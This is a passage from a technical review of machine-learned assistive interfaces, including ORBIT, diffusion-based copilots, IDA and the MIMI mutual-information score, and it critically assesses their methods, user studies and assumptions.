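where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of recorded attempts $\tau$, and the cross-entropy $H$ is large when a prediction is confident and wrong. Knowing which corner the user was after helps the decoder predict which corner pays off, so this loss is meant to make the encoder put that into the code. On its own, it doesn't reliably do so.

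Users who reach a corner usually meant to, so the decoder can do well by predicting success at every corner without using the code. Gao and colleagues prevent this by adding made-up negative examples, in which they pair the positions from one attempt with the code from another and label every pair a failure. For example, the top-right corner is labeled a success with the code from its own attempt and a failure with the code from an attempt at the bottom left.

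With four equally likely targets, a quarter of the made-up negatives at a target are wrong, because both attempts had the same target. The real successes outweigh these wrong negatives. The navigation loss gives the successes as much total weight as all the made-up negatives, and most of the made-up negatives involve positions that never earned a reward.

A third term, the same information bottleneck that Chen and colleagues used in ASHA, helps to stop the networks from memorising individual attempts.

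These terms weren't enough for another task, in which a simulated robot arm pushed a puck to one of four places. The encoder takes rewards as input because an attempt's success or failure is evidence of what the user wanted. On this task, though, its codes recorded whether the attempt had succeeded, so they formed one cluster for successes and one for failures instead of one per target. Gao and colleagues fixed this by training another network to tell the two clusters apart and penalising the encoder when that network could identify codes from failed attempts. They recommend plotting the codes for each new task to see whether it needs this fix, so someone still has to inspect them.

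### Grading the recorded actions

ORBIT then estimates how good each recorded action was for that attempt's target by learning the action value $Q(s,a;z)$ and the state value $V(s;z)$, where $z$ is the code for the whole attempt. As in ASHA, the system can evaluate a movement better after the attempt than the interface could at the time.

Ordinary Q-learning would update $Q$ using the best next action, $\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$. With recordings, the apparent best action may be one that nobody tried. If its estimated value is too high, no new experience will correct it, and the error spreads to earlier steps. Implicit Q-learning, which Kostrikov, Nair and Levine introduced in 2021, avoids this by never asking about unrecorded actions. It fits $V$ to the values of the recorded actions with a lopsided squared error,

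$$w\,\big(Q(s,a;z) - V(s;z)\big)^2$$

where the weight $w$ is 0.8 if $Q$ is above $V$ and 0.2 if it is below. It then fits $Q$ to $r + \gamma V(s';z)$.

Suppose two actions are equally common in some state and have values of 10 and 0. An ordinary average would set $V$ to 5. Here $V$ satisfies $0.8(10 - V) = 0.2V$, so it is 8. This is close to the value of the better recorded action, and it avoids the risk of searching for a maximum among untested actions.

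### Turning grades into an interface

The interface itself learns by imitation, but it copies good actions more than bad ones:

$$\ell_{\text{WBC}} = \sum_{\tau \in \mathcal{D}} \sum_t -\log \pi_\theta\big(a_t \mid s_t;\, e_\eta(h_{0:t})\big)\; e^{\beta A(s_t,a_t;z)}$$

Here $A = Q - V$ is the advantage, and $\beta$ is 1/3 in the navigation task. Every step before success in that task loses one point, so (ignoring discounting) an advantage of 3 means saving about three steps. An action with that advantage has a weight of $e^{1} \approx 2.7$, and one that wastes three steps has a weight of about 0.37. Imitation keeps the interface near recorded actions, while this weighting keeps it from reproducing the default's mistakes.

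During use, the interface can't know how the attempt will end. It has its own history encoder $e_\eta$, which sees only the past positions and commands, $h_{0:t}$. Gao and colleagues first tried a recurrent network for this, but it overfitted to the sequences of positions in the recordings. That matters more here than for the trajectory encoder, because a better interface takes the user through sequences that the recordings don't contain. This is a case of distribution shift. The version they adopted makes a separate estimate of the code at each moment and multiplies them:

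$$e_\eta(z \mid h_{0:t}) \propto \prod_i \mathcal{N}\big(z \mid f^\mu(s_i,x_i),\, f^\sigma(s_i,x_i)\big)$$

A clear glance gives a narrow distribution, so it counts for much more than an ambiguous one. The older goal-inference methods multiplied evidence together in much the same way, but a designer had to supply the goals and the user model.

The product ignores the order of the glances, and in the navigation task it covers only the last 30 steps. One participant got through the gaps with the default interface by looking one way and then quickly the other. This encoder could find such a habit hard to detect, although the positions attached to each glance carry some information about the order.

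### Learning from the current user

After each live attempt, ORBIT updates its networks, drawing half of every batch from the old recordings to preserve what the networks learned from them. It stops training the reward decoder and penalises the trajectory encoder for drifting from its pre-trained version, because the meaning of the codes could otherwise shift while the value functions and the interface still depended on them. It drops the made-up negatives because by then the decoder already uses the code.

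Fine-tuning also allows co-adaptation, in which the user and the interface change together. In the recordings, a person looks in the direction they want the dot to move. With ORBIT, several participants started by looking at the target or the next gap, and went back to looking in the direction they wanted the dot to move when it got stuck. Gao and colleagues had told participants how each interface worked, so the instructions may explain some of this behavior.

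### The gaze study

A first-time user has no recordings of their own, which researchers call the cold-start problem. In the study, the paper's first author supplied the recordings for everyone. He made 1,200 attempts with the default interface over 12 sessions, each with a fresh calibration. At the study's average of about 18 seconds per attempt, that is about six hours of steering by eye.

Twelve people, with an average age of 22, then made 100 attempts with the default interface and 200 with ORBIT, in varying order. A program reported success or failure in their place. Gao and colleagues justified this by noting that automatic rewards had closely matched users' own feedback in the X2T gaze study.

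ORBIT overtook the default interface after about 100 attempts, or 30 minutes, which is as long as participants ever used the default. People can get better at using the default interface even though it doesn't change, and on average participants mildly agreed that they had (4.92 out of 7). The comparison would have been fairer if they had made 200 attempts with the default, as they did with ORBIT.

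Participants who had struggled with the default interface gained the most from ORBIT, while those who were already good with the default could do slightly worse. Participants also gained more when their average command signal during calibration was closer to the first author's. When the first author used ORBIT, it overtook the default in fewer than 20 attempts and eventually succeeded every time. He had far more practice than anyone else, so the similarity of his signals to the recordings probably isn't the only reason for his results.

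The average command signal could reflect a person's face, posture or lighting as well as how they use their eyes. If so, the people whose signals differ most from the recorded ones may include those with unusual eye movements or head positions, who are more common among users of assistive interfaces than among students.

Participants strongly agreed that ORBIT improved over time (6.17, against 2.50 for the default). They felt slightly less in control with it (4.17 against 4.50) and rated it slightly lower on responding to their input as they expected (3.67 against 4.33), though neither of these two differences was significant.

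### How much of the gain comes from reinforcement learning?

Gao and colleagues tested parts of ORBIT with a simulated user whose commands were noisy and often delayed. Except for the one in the last row of the table, every learned version trained only on recordings, without fine-tuning. These recordings covered 1,000 attempts unless the row gives another number.

| Version | Success | Average steps per attempt |
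|---|---|---|
| Default interface | 79.9% | 98 |
| Imitates all recorded attempts | 72.5% | 117 |
| Imitates successful attempts only | 90.0% | 95 |
| Plain implicit Q-learning, no intent code | 28.5% | 147 |
| ORBIT | 95.2% | 66 |
| ORBIT without made-up negatives | 29.7% | 146 |
| ORBIT without the bottleneck | 35.9% | 139 |
| ORBIT without a separate history encoder | 68.9% | 95 |
| ORBIT grading actions from partial attempts | 66.9% | 106 |
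| ORBIT with an encoder that doesn't predict reward | 27.9% | 148 |
| ORBIT on 500 attempts | 89.5% | 77 |
| ORBIT on 100 attempts | 69.3% | 103 |
| No recordings, 500 live attempts | 17.9% | 176 |

Discarding the failures and copying the rest raises the success rate from the default's 80% to 90%, and ORBIT raises it to 95%. Each step halves the failure rate, but about two thirds of the improvement in success rate comes from using only the final success signal and a filter, without reinforcement learning.

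Filtered imitation does little for speed, saving only 3 steps out of 98, because it copies the detours in successful attempts. ORBIT saves 32 because it grades individual movements and can combine good stretches from different attempts. Trained on 500 attempts, ORBIT matches the success rate of filtered imitation trained on 1,000, and it takes fewer steps. At the pace of the human study, halving the recordings in this way would save about two and a half hours.

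Plain implicit Q-learning, which Gao and colleagues describe as an offline version of Reddy and colleagues' method without its extra assumptions, does far worse than copying everything. ORBIT does about as badly if its encoder trains on the value losses instead of on predicting reward, or if the made-up negative examples are missing. ORBIT's success therefore depends mostly on how it infers intent, and Q-learning helps only once that is in place.

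With 100 recorded attempts, ORBIT does worse than the default interface that produced them. Someone with half an hour of recordings would do better to keep their existing interface, at least at first. The table doesn't include filtered imitation on 100 attempts, the comparison most useful to a designer with little data.

The human study doesn't answer this question either, because participants compared ORBIT only with the default. An interface that copied successes and kept adding new ones might have achieved much of ORBIT's improvement over the default. The simulated user always signals in the same way, so these results can't show which parts of ORBIT matter most when a new user differs from the person in the recordings.

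Results on other tasks were mixed. In Lunar Lander with simulated commands, ORBIT raised the success rate from 66.9% with the default interface to 85.5%. ORBIT also beat the default interface on the pushing task, where the first author gave commands by eye gaze, but fine-tuning didn't substantially improve ORBIT's performance.

### Has ORBIT lifted the three assumptions?

Gao and colleagues present ORBIT as removing the need to assume a prior interface, a task distribution and a task-agnostic reward. The designer no longer has to specify these, but the recordings still depend on much the same things.

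X2T needs the default interface at every selection because it multiplies its own predictions by the default's probabilities. ORBIT never queries the default, which could therefore be a commercial product whose code is secret, or one that has since stopped working. But someone must have used the default successfully, and Gao and colleagues state that it has to be good enough to produce useful behaviour. In their study, the default came from supervised calibration, in which the user looked at four known places while the webcam took 20 pictures for each. So although ORBIT doesn't need these labels itself, they were used in producing the data it learns from.

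If a person has no usable interface, the recordings have to come from somebody else. Pre-training on the first author's data gave the 12 participants a workable start. Gao and colleagues expect that more varied data from many users would reduce the problem of differences between people. Kaifosh and Reardon's results with thousands of wristband users make that plausible, although they trained their decoders on labelled movements, which are much more informative than a success signal at the end of an attempt.

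ORBIT also still depends on a task distribution. The goals were four corners in both the recorded attempts and the participants' attempts, and no experiment tested whether a user could stop in the middle of a room. With ASHA, the designer has to think of each task and write a reward function for it, whereas with ORBIT, a task enters the data when someone completes it using the default interface. This saves the designer work, and the data would probably cover people's common tasks well if they recorded their daily use.

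Rare tasks are harder to learn because they provide few examples. A task that makes up 1% of 1,200 attempts has 12. With the simulated user, 100 attempts provided about 25 examples per corner, and the resulting interface was worse than the default. The interface might reuse skills from common tasks, such as getting through a gap, but it might also learn to mistake a glance at a rare target for one at a common target nearby.

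In the navigation and pushing tasks, Gao and colleagues added a small task-agnostic penalty of one point per step to encourage faster completion. Most people would like the dot to arrive sooner, but someone carrying a full cup with a robot arm might want to move more slowly, and the system couldn't learn how much more slowly from their button press at the end.

Finally, ORBIT can learn only from data recorded with a user present, so every step takes someone's time. ASHA's robot could practise without a user for a million simulated steps. Gao and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of data in future work.

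### Pulling a command towards an expert's

Another group of methods learns from recorded demonstrations of a task done well. *To the Noise and Back* (Yoneda, Sun and colleagues, 2023) uses a diffusion model, the kind of program behind many image generators. The model learns to remove random noise that has been added to real examples. Here the examples are an expert's actions in each state, with the expert's goal deleted.

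To help a user, the system takes their action $a^h$ and adds some noise:

$$\tilde{a} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_k}\; a^h + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_k}\;\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is standard random noise and $\bar\alpha_k$ falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as the number of noising steps $k$ rises. If $\bar\alpha_k$ is 0.64, the result is 0.8 times the user's action plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.6. The model then removes noise for the same number of steps. Suppose experts in this state either steer firmly left or firmly right. A shaky command to the left still points roughly left after the noise, so the model will usually turn it into a firm left. The user's intention survives because the noise only blurs it.

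The designer sets a ratio $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, the share of the full noising process that the system applies to the user's action. The action passes through unchanged at 0, and nothing of it remains at 1. In one simulation, a pilot who wanted the left of two goals reached it more often as $\gamma$ rose, until $\gamma$ was so high that the craft went left and right equally often.

Training needs no user, user model or reward function. Yoneda and colleagues explicitly assume that whatever the user wants has some probability in the demonstrations. They also assume, less explicitly, that the user's command is already an action. Their method adds noise to the command, which works for a joystick movement but can't turn a picture of someone's eyes into a motor torque. ORBIT learns to translate such input into actions, while the diffusion methods need an existing interface to do it.

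In a study with 17 people, average success at Lunar Lander rose from 1.8% to 32.4%. In a version where they had to fly to a point, it rose from 17.1% to 34.7%. Both gains were statistically significant, although participants still crashed or left the screen on more than 60% of flights in each version. Another 14 people used a real robot arm to put a disc on one of two posts. Their success rate rose from 89% to 100%, and the average attempt fell from 209 steps to 144.

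In one simulated task, the copilot helped a pilot use an arm to push a block into one of two zones. When the pilot did nothing, the arm still pushed the block into the intended zone 41% of the time and into the other zone 53% of the time. Every demonstration ended with the block in a zone, so the copilot treats inaction as a poor attempt at pushing. If someone stopped to rest or wanted the block left alone, the arm would carry on without them.

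### Intervening only when every goal agrees

*To the Noise and Back* uses the same amount of noise to correct every command. *Shared Autonomy with IDA* starts from the same kind of copilot and adds a test for when to use it. The system uses an expert's value function to compare the copilot's action with the pilot's under each possible goal, and the copilot acts only if its action is better for every goal.

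As an invented example, suppose there are three landing pads. The pilot's action is worth 9, 5 and 2 for them, and the copilot's is worth 6, 7 and 8. The copilot's action is better for two of the pads, but the pilot keeps control because they may want the first. If the pilot's action would flip the craft, it is worth 1 for every pad, so the copilot's action is better for all three and the copilot takes over. Adding goals to the list can only make the copilot intervene less often, so a designer who isn't sure should make the list longer.

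Eight people played Lunar Lander in all three ways without knowing which was which:

| | Success | Crash | Ran out of time | Landed elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 14.0% | 85.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Copilot always on | 68.2% | 3.6% | 13.8% | 14.4% |
| IDA | 91.7% | 8.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The copilot that was always on crashed least, but more than a quarter of its flights ended with the craft in the air or in the wrong place. IDA crashed more than twice as often but did much better overall, and participants rated it higher for ease, control and autonomy. As with Reddy and colleagues' copilots, the system with the fewest crashes was not the best one.

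The always-on copilot did worse still when the goal could be anywhere. In a simulated reaching task, an expert pilot hit 18.8 targets a minute alone and none with that copilot, perhaps because the copilot couldn't infer exactly where the pilot was aiming. With IDA, the expert still hit 18.8, and a noisy pilot's rate rose from 1.6 to 3.3.

IDA comes with a proof that a near-optimal pilot will do no worse with it than alone. But "near-optimal" is defined by the expert's value function, and only for the listed goals. A pilot who wants to hover and look at the ground has a goal that isn't on the list of landing pads. Descending may be better than hovering for every listed pad, in which case the copilot takes over.

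When the designer doesn't know the goals, IDA can use made-up ones, treating every position the arm could reach next as a possible goal. The noisy pilot then hit 2.9 targets a minute instead of 3.3, and the expert's rate fell to 18.0. Made-up goals therefore largely remove the need for a goal list, at least for reaching. The expert still had to train in simulation with a reward function for up to 3 million steps before it could supply the demonstrations or the values.

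### Where the demonstrations come from

Yoneda and colleagues also trained their experts for Lunar Lander and block pushing with reward functions, and deleted the experts' failed attempts. The copilot needs no reward function of its own, but its training data depends on the ones used to train the experts.

People can provide demonstrations instead. *FlashBack* (Sun, Ji and colleagues, 2025) used 180 demonstrations of putting pegs into holes with a real robot arm, which took two experienced operators an hour to record. Its copilot treats the user's action as an expert action with noise added, and removes the noise in one step instead of many small ones. This took 1 to 2 milliseconds in Lunar Lander, compared with 10 to 19 for the earlier method. In a study with 10 people, who each made six attempts per condition, successful peg insertions rose from 40 out of 60 (66.7%) to 50 out of 60 (83.3%),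 which is encouraging but not much data.

Sun and colleagues point out that if the demonstrations are all clean and similar, the copilot corrects precisely but may reject movements that are safe but unusual, while if they are varied, it has trouble telling essential movements from incidental ones. Someone with a tremor or a limited range of motion may have good reason to approach a hole from an odd angle, which an experienced operator's demonstrations are unlikely to include.

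Sha and colleagues object to the whole approach. If you already have a policy good enough to guide the user, they argue, then steering the robot by hand is often no longer the main problem, and the hard part was getting the policy. Their own copilot avoids needing an expert by training with a stand-in for the user, which picks commands from less than five minutes of recordings, failures included. (As described earlier, it does need a reward function that includes the target's position.)

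The objection is strong for a factory, where a robot that knows how to do the job could do it alone. It is weaker for assistive interfaces, because a robot that can fetch any object in the kitchen still doesn't know which one the user wants. But it does show that the main difficulty with these methods is obtaining expert behaviour for everything a user might want, which again requires the designer to specify the task distribution.

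The newest systems get that behaviour from large pre-trained models. In Assistron, Song and colleagues use a vision-language-action model without retraining it, and treat the joystick command $u$ as a noisy measurement of the action $a$ that the user wants:

$$p(a \mid u) \propto p(u \mid a)\,p(a)$$

The model supplies $p(a)$, a distribution over sensible actions given the camera image and the user's spoken instruction. The designer chooses how precise to assume the joystick is. In a one-dimensional version, suppose $p(a)$ has mean 0 and variance 1, and the joystick input is 1. If the joystick's assumed variance is also 1, the combined action is 0.5 on average; if it is 0.25, the average is 0.8. The system applies this correction while the model is still generating the movement, so the result is more likely to remain sensible under $p(a)$.

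This removes the need to collect demonstrations for each task, but coverage depends on data that the designer didn't choose and may not be able to inspect. Song and colleagues cite a benchmark in which the model they use succeeded on its own just under 47% of the time. They attribute many such failures to imprecise contact with objects, so Assistron has the user steer at those moments. In their user study, Assistron succeeded more often than the model alone and took less effort than plain joystick control. A person who can only move their eyes would first need another interface to turn their gaze into joystick commands.

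## Learning without any reward from the user: mutual information between commands and effects

ORBIT still needs a success or failure signal after every attempt, and some people can't give one. In *First Contact*, Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022) tried to train an interface without any feedback. Their method, MIMI (mutual information-maximizing interface), also needs no list of tasks, old recordings or earlier interface. It starts from a random mapping of commands to actions, lets the person use it for a while, and scores the mapping using only the person's commands and what happened after them.

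The idea is that people give less noisy commands when an interface is intuitive. For example, people press the key they mean on a familiar keyboard, but hesitate, guess and try several keys if someone has rearranged it. So a program might find a good interface by searching for mappings that make the user's commands less noisy, without information about what the commands are for.

### Entropy and mutual information

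MIMI's score is built from entropy and mutual information, the same quantities that robots use to discover varied skills. For a command $x$, the entropy, or unpredictability, is

$$\mathcal{H}(x) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

Four equally frequent commands have an entropy of 2 bits, because it takes two yes-or-no questions to find out which one the user gave. If the user always gives the same command, the entropy is 0.

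The conditional entropy $\mathcal{H}(x \mid y)$ is the average unpredictability that remains in $x$ once we know $y$. Mutual information is again the entropy minus the conditional entropy, $\mathcal{I}(x;y) = \mathcal{H}(x) - \mathcal{H}(x \mid y)$. It is 0 if $y$ gives no information about $x$, and it equals $\mathcal{H}(x)$ if $y$ determines $x$.

MIMI's score adds two pieces of mutual information. The first, $\mathcal{I}(s;x)$, is between the current state $s$ and the command, and it covers how the user responds to what they see. The second, $\mathcal{I}(x;s' \mid s)$, is between the command and the next state $s'$, given the current one, and it covers how much the command tells us about what happens next. (It is closely related to empowerment, a measure of how much an agent can affect its surroundings.)

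Reddy and colleagues include both pieces because the second has the same value for a normal keyboard and one with rearranged keys. Each key still types one character, so the user has as much control. The first piece is supposed to distinguish the two keyboards, because $\mathcal{H}(x \mid s)$ is high when a confused user gives different commands in the same situation. Penalising $\mathcal{H}(x \mid s)$ alone would favour an interface so frustrating that the user gives up and keeps repeating one command. The first piece therefore also contains $\mathcal{H}(x)$, which is high when the user gives a wide range of commands overall.

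Written out, the sum is

$$\big(\mathcal{H}(x) - \mathcal{H}(x \mid s)\big) + \big(\mathcal{H}(x \mid s) - \mathcal{H}(x \mid s,s')\big) = \mathcal{H}(x) - \mathcal{H}(x \mid s,s') = \mathcal{I}(x;(s,s'))$$

The right-hand side is the score that MIMI maximises. But $\mathcal{H}(x \mid s)$, the term meant to capture intuitiveness, has cancelled.

### Four commands

A small example, which isn't in the paper, illustrates the consequence. Four keys move a cursor up, down, left and right, and the user presses each equally often, so $\mathcal{H}(x)$ is 2 bits. In a scrambled layout, the "up" key might move the cursor left and the "left" key might move it down, but each key still has a different effect.

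| User's presses | Interface | $\mathcal{H}(x \mid s)$ | First piece | Second piece | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Familiar or scrambled | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 bits |
| Partly predictable from the state | Familiar or scrambled | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 bits |
| Fully predictable from the state | Familiar or scrambled | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 bits |
| Random | Keys merged in pairs | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 bit |
| Random | Keys do nothing | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 bits |
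| Fully predictable from the state | Keys do nothing | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 bits |

In the first three rows, we can work out the key from the cursor's movement, so the score is always 2 bits. A familiar layout may well make the user more predictable, which raises the first piece. But if we can already predict the key from the state, we learn nothing new about it from the cursor's movement, so the second piece falls by the same amount.

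The score does fall when the user loses control. If two keys move the cursor left and the other two move it right, and the user presses keys at random, the movement narrows the key down only to two, so the score drops to 1 bit.

The last row is more worrying because the score is as high as it can be even though the keys do nothing. Suppose the cursor drifts around the screen by itself, and the user presses "left" whenever it is on the right, "down" whenever it is at the top, and so on. The score is high because the cursor's position predicts the presses.

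Even without the cancellation, $\mathcal{H}(x \mid s)$ would be an awkward measure of confusion. A user who starts from the centre of the screen and wants to reach a different corner each time gives different commands in the same state. The interface doesn't observe the intended task, so it can't distinguish this variation from noise.

### Estimating the score

Nobody knows the probabilities in these formulas for a real user. MIMI estimates the score from recorded triples $(s, x, s')$ with a method called TUBA, which trains two neural networks. One network, $T$, learns to give high values to commands that really went with a transition from $s$ to $s'$, and low values to commands $\bar{x}$ drawn at random from the recordings. The other, $a$, sets a baseline for each transition. Together they maximise

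$$\mathbb{E}\big[T(x,s,s')\big] - \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{e^{T(\bar{x},s,s')}}{e^{a(s,s')}} + a(s,s') - 1\right]$$

which, apart from sampling error, never exceeds the true mutual information. After perfect training, $e^{T-a}$ is the number of times more probable a command is given this transition than it is overall. In the first row of the table, that ratio is 4 for the key the user really pressed, and $\log_2 4$ gives the correct 2 bits.

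If training stops early, the ratio might have reached only 2 for the right key and 2/3 for each of the others. The estimate is then $\log_2 2$, or 1 bit, the same as for an interface that merges its keys in pairs.

Reddy and colleagues stop training the networks after 1,000 steps of 64 examples each, because the user has to wait during training. They argue that this is enough, since MIMI only compares interfaces and doesn't need exact values of the mutual information. That works if the estimate falls short by a similar amount for every interface. If the networks learn some relationships faster than others, MIMI will favour interfaces that are easy for the networks to learn, which aren't necessarily easy for people. The researchers calculate the final estimate on recordings not used in training, so that the networks can't score well by memorising a small dataset.

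### Searching for a better interface

In the experiments with live users, the interface is a linear formula with a few adjustable parameters. The user makes 10 attempts with each setting of these parameters, and MIMI calculates a single score for all 10. MIMI chooses the settings by Bayesian optimisation. The first few are random, to provide initial data. MIMI then fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the score of untried settings and how uncertain each prediction is. The next setting is one whose predicted score is high, or uncertain enough that the actual score could be high.

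Reddy and colleagues call MIMI reinforcement learning because the interface changes to raise a reward that comes from interaction with a person. But MIMI learns much less from each attempt than ORBIT does, because it gets one number for every 10 attempts, while ORBIT grades individual movements.

### Does the score pick out good interfaces?

Reddy and colleagues first calculated the score on data from earlier studies, which covered over 540,000 time steps in five domains. The domains were typing with X2T, ASHA's switch and bottle tasks, the 2018 Lunar Lander copilot, and another Lunar Lander study that compared players with and without assistance. They checked whether users who did better with an interface also had higher mutual information scores. The score predicted performance in four of the five domains, with an average rank correlation of 0.43, where 1 means that the two rankings agree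 perfectly and 0 that they are unrelated.

In every domain, the interface with the highest average score also had the highest average performance. This result is weaker than it sounds, because the second Lunar Lander study had only two conditions and X2T had three.

The typing data show how the score can predict performance without measuring intuitiveness. This analysis treats each selection as a separate episode that starts from the same blank state. Because that starting state is always the same, it gives no information about the command, and the first part of the score is exactly 0. The rest of the score is the amount of information the typed button gives about the picture of the user's eyes. If the interface always types the same button for the same picture, this amount equals the entropy of the typed buttons, which is at most 3 bits for eight buttons.

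An accurate interface scores well when the user needs all eight buttons equally, because it uses them about equally. An interface that always typed the button opposite the one the user was looking at would also score well. The correlation of 0.45 in this domain may therefore come from badly calibrated interfaces that type some buttons too often and others hardly ever. Detecting these interfaces is useful, but they could produce the correlation even if the user's commands were equally orderly with every interface.

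### Choosing how far ahead to look

The correlation was at first strongly negative on the data from the 2018 copilot. That copilot prevents crashes by overruling many of the pilot's key presses, so a key press reveals little about where the craft will be one step later. Unassisted pilots had more control over the next step, but they crashed.

Reddy and colleagues changed the score to $\mathcal{I}(x_t;(s_t,s_{t+\Delta}))$, the mutual information between the command and the pair of states at the time of the command and $\Delta$ steps later. The correlation stayed negative for small values of $\Delta$. It became positive when $\Delta$ was 1,000 steps, the maximum length of an episode, because a pilot who hasn't crashed has more influence on where the craft ends up. They also set $\Delta$ to the maximum episode length for ASHA's bottle task.

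They found the right offset by comparing the scores with the true rewards, which a designer using MIMI would not have. If the designer chose $\Delta = 1$ for the Lander, MIMI would give higher scores to interfaces without crash prevention. Reddy and colleagues call the need to choose $\Delta$ the main limit on the method's generality, because the choice depends on whether users want to control what happens next or what has happened by the end. One person may want both from the same interface, for instance when reaching for a cup and then keeping it level.

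The designer also has to decide what counts as the state. For both Lunar Lander datasets, the researchers used only the craft's horizontal position. That makes sense for a game about landing between two flags, but the designer needs some knowledge of the game to see that horizontal position matters more than fuel use, for example.

A long offset also makes it harder to interpret the score as influence. Pilots press "left" more often when the flags are to the left, and a successful flight ends at the flags, so the key press would predict the final position even if the copilot somehow knew the target and ignored every press. A high score would still indicate success, but not that the pilot had control.

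### The rotated mouse

Reddy and colleagues tested whether raising the score improves an interface by having 12 people, with an average age of 27, steer a cursor from the centre of the screen to a random target. The interface rotated their mouse commands by a fixed angle, so at 90 degrees, pushing right might move the cursor up. The angle was the only parameter MIMI could change.

Each participant made 10 attempts with each of five random angles and also used MIMI, which tried at most 30 angles for 10 attempts each. The order of the two phases varied between participants. Training took under half an hour in total. Participants did much better with MIMI's later interfaces than with the random ones, and nearly matched a program that always went straight to the target. Across users and interfaces, the rank correlation between the score and performance was 0.87.

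For most participants, MIMI ended up near either 0 degrees (a normal mouse) or 180 degrees (a fully inverted one). Participants' comments fit this result. One wrote that with a 180-degree rotation they imagined doing the opposite of what they normally did, and that 90 degrees was the hardest. Another found angles near 0 and 180 easier than those near 90 and 270.

This result is better than we would expect from the four-command example. Under any rotation, each mouse position produces a different cursor velocity, so in the middle of the screen the movement reveals the command equally well at every angle. Something else must have affected the measured score, and there are several possible explanations.

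One is the edge of the screen, where Reddy and colleagues observed that confused users sometimes got stuck because they forgot how to steer away. When the cursor is against an edge, several commands can have the same effect, as when two keys do the same thing, and the score falls.

Another possibility is that stuck users repeat themselves. Suppose a user makes 10 attempts at 10 different targets, each lasting 30 steps with the mouse held in a different fixed position. The commands then have an entropy of about 3.3 bits. If the user gets stuck on one attempt and it lasts 300 steps, its command makes up more than half of the data, and the entropy drops to 2.5 bits. But confusion could also raise the score. One participant said they had at first twirled the mouse around to find the right heading, which produces a wide variety of commands.

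The estimator's short training might also contribute. The cursor moves only a little in one time step, so a network may need many examples to learn to infer the command from that movement. When a user steers straight to the target, the cursor's position also indicates the command, since a cursor to the right of centre usually means the user is steering it to the right. The estimator could learn that pattern sooner. If so, orderly commands would raise the estimate without raising the true mutual information, and MIMI would work partly because its estimator is imperfect.

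Reddy and colleagues report only the total score, so their results don't separate these explanations. Repeating the study on a screen without edges, or training the estimator for much longer on the same recordings, would help tell them apart.

Practice also complicates the comparison. Participants made up to 300 attempts with MIMI but only 50 with random interfaces. As MIMI settled on an angle, they also got more practice at that angle, whereas the random angles changed every 10 attempts. *Creating new functional circuits for action via brain-machine interfaces*, a review, reports that people readily learn to use arbitrary and unintuitive mappings from muscle activity or hand posture. A group that kept one random angle for all 300 attempts would have been a useful comparison. However, practice doesn't explain why MIMI tended to settle on 0 or 180 degrees. If practice were the only cause,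 the final angles would be spread around the circle.

The normal mouse and the inverted one also get equal scores. The same problem arises with Ann, who looks at the switch she wants, and Bob, who looks away from it, because an interface that always picks the right switch transmits as much information as one that always picks the wrong one. With MIMI, the user has to learn which of the two they have. Participants agreed that the system improved (5.83 out of 7, against 3.33 for the random interfaces), but they didn't rate it significantly higher on responding as they expected (4.75 against 4.17).

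### Flying with one hand

In the other live test, the paper's first author was the only user and played Lunar Lander with hand gestures. A webcam measured the distances from his thumb to each of his other four fingertips. The interface, which had eight parameters, turned these four distances into two numbers, one for the main engine and one for the side thrusters.

After 200 episodes of training, he could manoeuvre the craft, usually avoid crashing, and occasionally land. Touching his thumb with his index finger fired the right thruster, touching it with his ring finger fired the left thruster and the main engine together, and curling all his fingers slightly fired the main engine. He could not fire the left thruster alone, but this did little harm because he wanted to descend slowly anyway. A designer would have struggled to work out these gestures in advance.

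The method worked even though no obvious mapping was available, which is encouraging. But the user knew how MIMI scored his commands and could already move all his fingers separately.

The interfaces in the live experiments had at most eight parameters, which Reddy and colleagues attribute to the length of a user study and the amount of data their search needs. Even a simple linear interface from ASHA's 128 gaze numbers to the arm's seven torques would have 896 parameters, and MIMI gets only one score for every 10 attempts. The researchers suggest combining the score with more data-efficient reinforcement learning, and testing it with people who are completely locked in and can't give explicit feedback.

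No one seems to have independently replicated the live results. MIMI's three authors also co-wrote the 2023 ORBIT paper (Gao and colleagues), which returned to using a success or failure signal from the user.

### How much can a total hide?

A score that adds up information over all commands can be high even when the user can't do something important. Suppose an interface gives two of the four keys their own effects but makes the "up" and "down" keys both move the cursor up. With random presses, it scores 1.5 bits. A second interface makes the correct movement 80% of the time and one of the other three movements otherwise, so it scores 0.96 bits. MIMI would choose the first interface, even though the user can never move down with it and would only have to press again to correct an error with the second.

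Kim, Ballyk and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, prove a related result for systems that decode a user's goal repeatedly and combine the answers. The expected total number of mistakes stays below a fixed limit if every pair of goals produces at least slightly different patterns of decoder outputs, but mistakes accumulate for as long as the system runs if two goals produce exactly the same pattern. The pair of goals that is hardest to tell apart determines how quickly the system can become reliable. Ranking systems by that speed can give a quite different order from ranking them by total mutual information.

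They illustrate this with two decoders of one person's brain signals that were both 35.1% accurate on validation data. In simulated reaching, one decoder accumulated 9.6 times as much extra distance from the goal as the other. This comparison is weaker than it appears, because the decoder that did better in the simulation was also more accurate on the recordings used for it (48.3% against 34.7%).

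Kim and colleagues assume that decoder outputs are independent of each other and of what the robot does. MIMI's users react to everything the interface does, so Kim and colleagues' theorem doesn't directly apply. It still suggests checking the worst pair of commands as well as the total.

### What adaptation can add

MIMI relies on people adapting to each interface, and adapting more easily to intuitive ones. But it replaces the interface every 10 attempts, possibly before the user has got used to it. *Neural Plasticity in Sensorimotor Brain–Machine Interfaces*, a review of work with brain implants, reports that completely retraining a decoder every day disrupts users' learning, while occasional adjustments don't seem to. It also cites models in which the system becomes unstable when the user and the algorithm learn at badly matched speeds.

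*Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Merel, Pianto and colleagues, 2015) analyses a model in which a user and a decoder that adapt together can't do better than the best fixed decoder with a user who learns it as well as possible. In that model, continual change has no value in itself. The hard part is finding that fixed decoder for an unfamiliar user, and MIMI can be seen as a way of looking for it.

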